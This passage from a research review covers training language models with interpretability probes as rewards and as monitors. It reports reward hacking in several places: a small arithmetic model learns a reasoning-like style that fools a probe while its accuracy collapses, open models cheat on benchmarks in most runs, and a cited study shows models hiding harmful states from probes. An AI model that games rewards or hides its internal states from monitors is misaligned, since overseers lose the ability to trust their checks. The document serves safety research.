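The main obstacle to wider use is that the developer must already know which intermediate variables the network should compute and what answer each swap should produce. Programs and simulators provide both, but most tasks people give to language models do not.

One alternative is to use another network as the causal model. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) describes a small model trained so that swaps in its hidden states had the same effects as swaps in a larger model's. It was better at predicting missing words and answering questions than a small model distilled in the standard way. But this training doesn't make the small model's states readable, since the larger model's states have no labels either.

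*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reduces what a researcher has to specify when searching a frozen model. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for how a swap should change them, and the model's own probabilities supply the rest. For a multiple-choice question, this doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But for the carry in two-digit addition, the list consists of the sums with and without the carry, so the researcher has to solve the problem to write it. The method would also be hard to use for teaching a new task, because a model that is still learning can't supply reliable answers.

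*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses no causal model. Its learner receives the results of interventions and must infer how the parts of a network function. This could help predict which parts matter, but it doesn't train a network to follow steps that a person chose.

Arithmetic word problems may be the easiest place to apply IIT to latent reasoning, because a program can take a worked solution, change one intermediate value and recalculate the later steps. The researchers who tested CALR already calculated answers this way to check its hidden steps. Training on these answers would require each step to have the right effect on the answer, whereas CALR's question-blind reader requires only that the steps together contain enough to produce it. Solutions in law or medicine rarely come as steps that a program can recalculate, so a developer would need another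 source of counterfactual answers.

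## Using a probe's score as a reward

A developer can also train a language model by reinforcement learning with a probe's score as the reward, without passing any gradient through the probe. The score may rise because the model behaves better, or only because the model has changed what the probe detects. In one experiment on hallucinations, the model's behaviour improved. In a small experiment on arithmetic, the score rose almost to its maximum while the model got much worse at the task.

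### Whose hidden states the probe reads

In the earlier cases, the readout was attached to the network being trained. A probe used for rewards can instead read a copy of the original model with frozen weights as it processes text written by the trained model.

Suppose the trained model writes output y with probability π(y), and the probe gives that output a score R(y). The usual methods of reinforcement learning for language models change the weights in the direction

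average over sampled outputs of R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. With a frozen copy, R(y) depends only on the text. Two models that write the same texts with the same probabilities earn the same reward, however differently they store information inside. The trained model therefore gains nothing by rearranging its own hidden states, but it can gain by writing text that misleads the probe on the copy.

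If the probe reads the trained model's own states, the score also depends on the weights being trained. The full gradient then has a second term, the average of ∇R(y), which favors changes to the hidden states that make the same text score higher. Withholding gradients leaves this term out. The remaining term favors only changes in what the model writes, though the hidden states may still shift because the same weights produce both the states and the text.

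When the probe reads a frozen copy, none of the trained model's own hidden states are supervised. The probe scores the trained model's text using the copy's internal states, so it can be faithful only as a measure of how good the behaviour is. It also depends on the reasoning being written out. If a model reasoned in hidden steps and wrote only its answer, the probe could not score the reasoning.

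### Rewarding corrections of false claims

The main positive result comes from Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Goodfire's researchers trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model, to correct its own false statements in long factual answers.

The researchers used four probes. The first finds factual claims in the text, and the second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model writes either a correction or a retraction, which admits that the claim may be wrong without correcting it. The third probe grades corrections and the fourth grades retractions, and their scores supply the reward. In one example the researchers selected, the model called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, then interrupted itself to say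 the number was seven.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, labeled the probes' training data by searching the web to check claims. Searching is too slow and expensive to repeat for every output during reinforcement learning, and the probes cost about 90 times less per correction. During training, all the reward scores came from a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The researchers also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so garbled text could not earn much reward even if the probe scored it highly.

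The main result is a 58% drop in hallucinations on 999 test prompts, but most of that drop occurs only if the probes keep running after training.

| Set-up | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original model, with probes and corrections | 31% |
| Trained model on its own | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections kept out of the running text | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 57% |
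| The same, using the best of 32 candidate corrections | 58% |

The original model achieved a little over half of the full reduction without reinforcement learning. Inserting a correction into the text also helps with later claims, because the model no longer builds on its mistake and may become more careful. Training accounts for the rest, and it modestly changed how the model writes even without the probes.

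The model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks also barely changed. The grading is the weaker point because Gemini judged the final answers with the same prompts and search tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so any systematic mistake in those labels could also inflate the result. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this risk.

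### Did the probes still work?

After training, the researchers used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, once with hidden states from the original model and once with states from the trained model. The chosen responses fixed or properly retracted essentially the same share of claims in both cases, although this comparison used only one training run.

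The two probes that detect false claims also worked on the trained model's states. About 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of the false claims. Training never rewarded the model for avoiding these probes, so it is less surprising that they still worked than that the reward probes did.

Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because the reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not have raised it by changing its own representations. The experiment does show that in about 360 training steps, the model did not learn to write text that fooled the copy on a large scale, and its own hidden states did not drift far enough to make the probes useless. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

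The result also shows that the model wasn't fully using information that probes could decode. When the untrained model graded its own corrections in words, its choices were nearly 15 percentage points worse than the probes' with 256 candidates. Goodfire suggests that ordinary training may reward confident answers, or that the model's fact-checking machinery may be poorly connected to its output. In either case, the model's behaviour was easy to improve.

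### An arithmetic model that learned the wrong lesson

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) describes a Stanford student project with the opposite outcome. The project used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 62 from 97, 11 and 46 by writing 97 − 46 + 11. A simple program can check every answer.

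They first trained the model with the checking program's verdict as the reward. They then fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.98 on 406 held-out problems. Using the probe as a filter, by choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts, raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

They then continued training for 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward.

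| Training step | Average probe score | Average score from the checking program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy report the fall in the last column as a 25-point loss of accuracy. The true loss may be slightly larger, because the program gives a tenth of a point to a wrong answer in the right format. In a separate evaluation of the model's first answers, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6%.

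A second run started from an earlier version of the model, before any reinforcement learning. The probe's score again reached 0.99, while accuracy on first answers fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. The model's outputs came to look like careful reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stock features, such as "step by step", numbered steps and words of verification. Under the ordinary reward, 15% of outputs had at least three of these features, and the number of features had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. Under the probe reward, every output had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. For example, when asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the probe-rewarded model wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

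The probe had probably learned to detect a style that usually accompanied correct answers, and training then broke that correlation. The style differed between the two runs. The first model rambled and gave many answers, while the second committed to one early.

It isn't clear how much of the rise in score came from changes in the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded the frozen copy from the latest version of the model at each round, whereas Goodfire kept the same copy throughout. Changes in the model's hidden states could therefore also have affected its later scores. Running the final outputs through the model from before training with the probe reward would separate this effect from that of the text. If the probe still gave those outputs high scores, the text alone would be enough to produce misleading scores.

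### Did the rewarded direction become causal?

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction changed the model's accuracy. Before training with the probe reward, there was no clear difference between pushing along the probe's direction and pushing in a random one. After training, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one at one of the three strengths tested. They conclude that training turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controlled it.

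This evidence is weak. The test used about 97 partly completed solutions. Before training with the probe reward, pushing at one strength had produced a 7.2-point difference in the opposite direction, which Yeung and Ramaswamy treated as noise. Most of the gap after training came from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while pushing along the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. At the highest strength, the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

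The study did include a good control, a second direction that also predicted correctness but that training had not rewarded. Its effect differed from that of a random direction by at most 1.6 points at any strength. This fits the study's explanation, but a larger test is needed to confirm it. Even if the effect is real, the rewarded direction gained influence while the model's answers got worse, so a model's reliance on a rewarded direction doesn't necessarily make that direction's score trustworthy.

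### Why an accurate probe can be a poor reward

A probe that is right on nearly all of a model's ordinary outputs can fail as a reward because training changes which outputs are common. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, and the probe scores them 0.90. Another 49% are plainly wrong and score 0.10. The remaining 1% are wrong but written in a convincing style, and they score 0.95. The probe rarely makes a mistake as a monitor, but using its score as a reward would favor the convincing wrong answers over the correct ones.

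Developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible policy then gives each kind of output a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β)

The convincing wrong answers make up about 5% of outputs at the optimum with β = 0.05, and about 75% with β = 0.01. When the penalty is weak, a small advantage in score is enough to make these answers common. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a penalty weight of 0.001.

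An independent check limits the damage. When the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the checking program's score, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, and accuracy did not collapse. In another version, the program alone supplied the reward, and the probe only chose which four of eight attempts the model would learn from. Accuracy did not suffer there either, and the model gave about half as many answers per attempt. Both versions scored slightly higher than training with the program alone, but not by a reliable margin. Both also require a way to check answers, and developers want probe rewards mainly for tasks that lack one.

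A robotics study, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), found a similar gap without training anything. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The robot's control model, Octo-Base, proposed several sequences of movements, and the experimenters chose the one that scored highest on internal features associated with success. They found these features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many components, few of which are active at once.

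The chosen movements had much higher feature scores than random choices, but the robot completed its task in only one of four simulated episodes. Random choices also succeeded once, while the unmodified model succeeded all four times. Four episodes are far too few to estimate a success rate. In this study, the feature was associated with success but didn't help to choose good actions. The study can't show how a model would adapt if trained on that score.

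Several factors could explain why the two training studies got different results. Goodfire used a much larger model, a frozen copy of it, extra quality ratings, and probes trained on examples of good and bad corrections. Training length alone does not explain the difference, because the arithmetic model failed within 100 steps and Goodfire trained for 360. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

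### Should interpretability be part of training?

The argument against using a probe's score as a reward was well known before either experiment. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) gave the objection its usual name. Training a model until a tool stops finding bad intentions may remove them or only hide them, and the developer can no longer use that tool to tell which happened. Mowshowitz therefore wants developers to train on a model's output and use tools that examine its internal workings only for inspection.

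*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes both writers and agrees with their objection to the straightforward version of this training for language models, but defends research into other versions. Experiments on attacks support the objection. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal states can look harmless to probes while harmful behaviour continues, though the model performed worse on a complex task.

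Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, also from February 2026, argues for using a probe's score as a reward. Developers now choose data and a reward, train the model, and find out afterwards what it learned. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to see what a model would learn from each example and select the parts worth keeping, an approach it calls intentional design. In its example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang, though a developer might want only the mathematics.

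Goodfire accepts that simple versions of this fail. If a developer just deletes the slang-related part of each update, the model learns the slang another way, because the data still reward it. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting" gradient descent, which means arranging training so that the desired change is easier to learn than a way around the tool. Goodfire presents the frozen copy as an example.

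The principle is reasonable but hard to apply in advance. The model in the second arithmetic run could have learned to answer more accurately, since the same starting model, trained for the same number of steps with the checking program's reward, had raised its accuracy on first answers from 29% to 55%. With the probe's reward, it learned the style instead. Nobody could have been sure beforehand which would be easier to learn, and Yeung and Ramaswamy could see the failure only because a program could check the answers. For a quality such as honesty, a developer might have no such check and see only that the score was rising.

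Withholding gradients removes the direct pressure on hidden states, but not the pressure to write text that the probe misjudges. Reinforcement learning is good at finding rare outputs that score well, since a kind of output that appears once in 10,000 samples will appear about 100 times in a million. The results of Goodfire's 360-step run are encouraging, but they can't show what would happen in a much longer run.

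Refitting the probe during training helps it stay accurate if the model starts to store information differently. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refits its probes when it trains through them. But every new probe then becomes part of the training signal. If a developer freezes the probe instead, they can still fit a new one after training and check whether the two agree.

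Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, so that the check stays independent. Fast tools such as probes would guide the training, and slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, would inspect the result. Goodfire acknowledges that this is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions about hidden states might fail together. The hallucination experiment doesn't test the proposal, because it used the same probes before and after training. A direct test would train a model against one tool and then measure whether a different tool had become less accurate, on a behaviour that the experimenters could check without either tool.

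The two sides disagree less about current practice than about principle. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview with two of Goodfire's founders, the company accepts that its methods are immature and probably unsuitable for today's most advanced models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to develop the methods at all. Research could show when they fail, but it could also encourage companies to adopt them before anyone knows when they fail.

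### Probes as monitors

A developer can act on a probe's warnings without rewarding the model for avoiding them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found that three leading open models cheated in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. The probes caught some cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed.

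Goodfire suggests using such warnings to pause a run, or to find and repair impossible tasks and faulty tests that encourage cheating before training continues. The repairs change what the model can gain by cheating, and the probe's score never enters the reward. Some pressure to evade the probe remains if developers keep adjusting the training until the probe stops flagging cheating, but it is much weaker than the pressure from using the probe's score to reward every output. The company is still researching how to prevent models from learning to cheat.

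Monitors that read internal states are becoming more important because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason for a change of direction at the AI company Anthropic, whose newer model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Rewarding a model for satisfying such a monitor would be riskier than using the monitor to raise alarms, because training would favour the outputs that the monitor misjudges.
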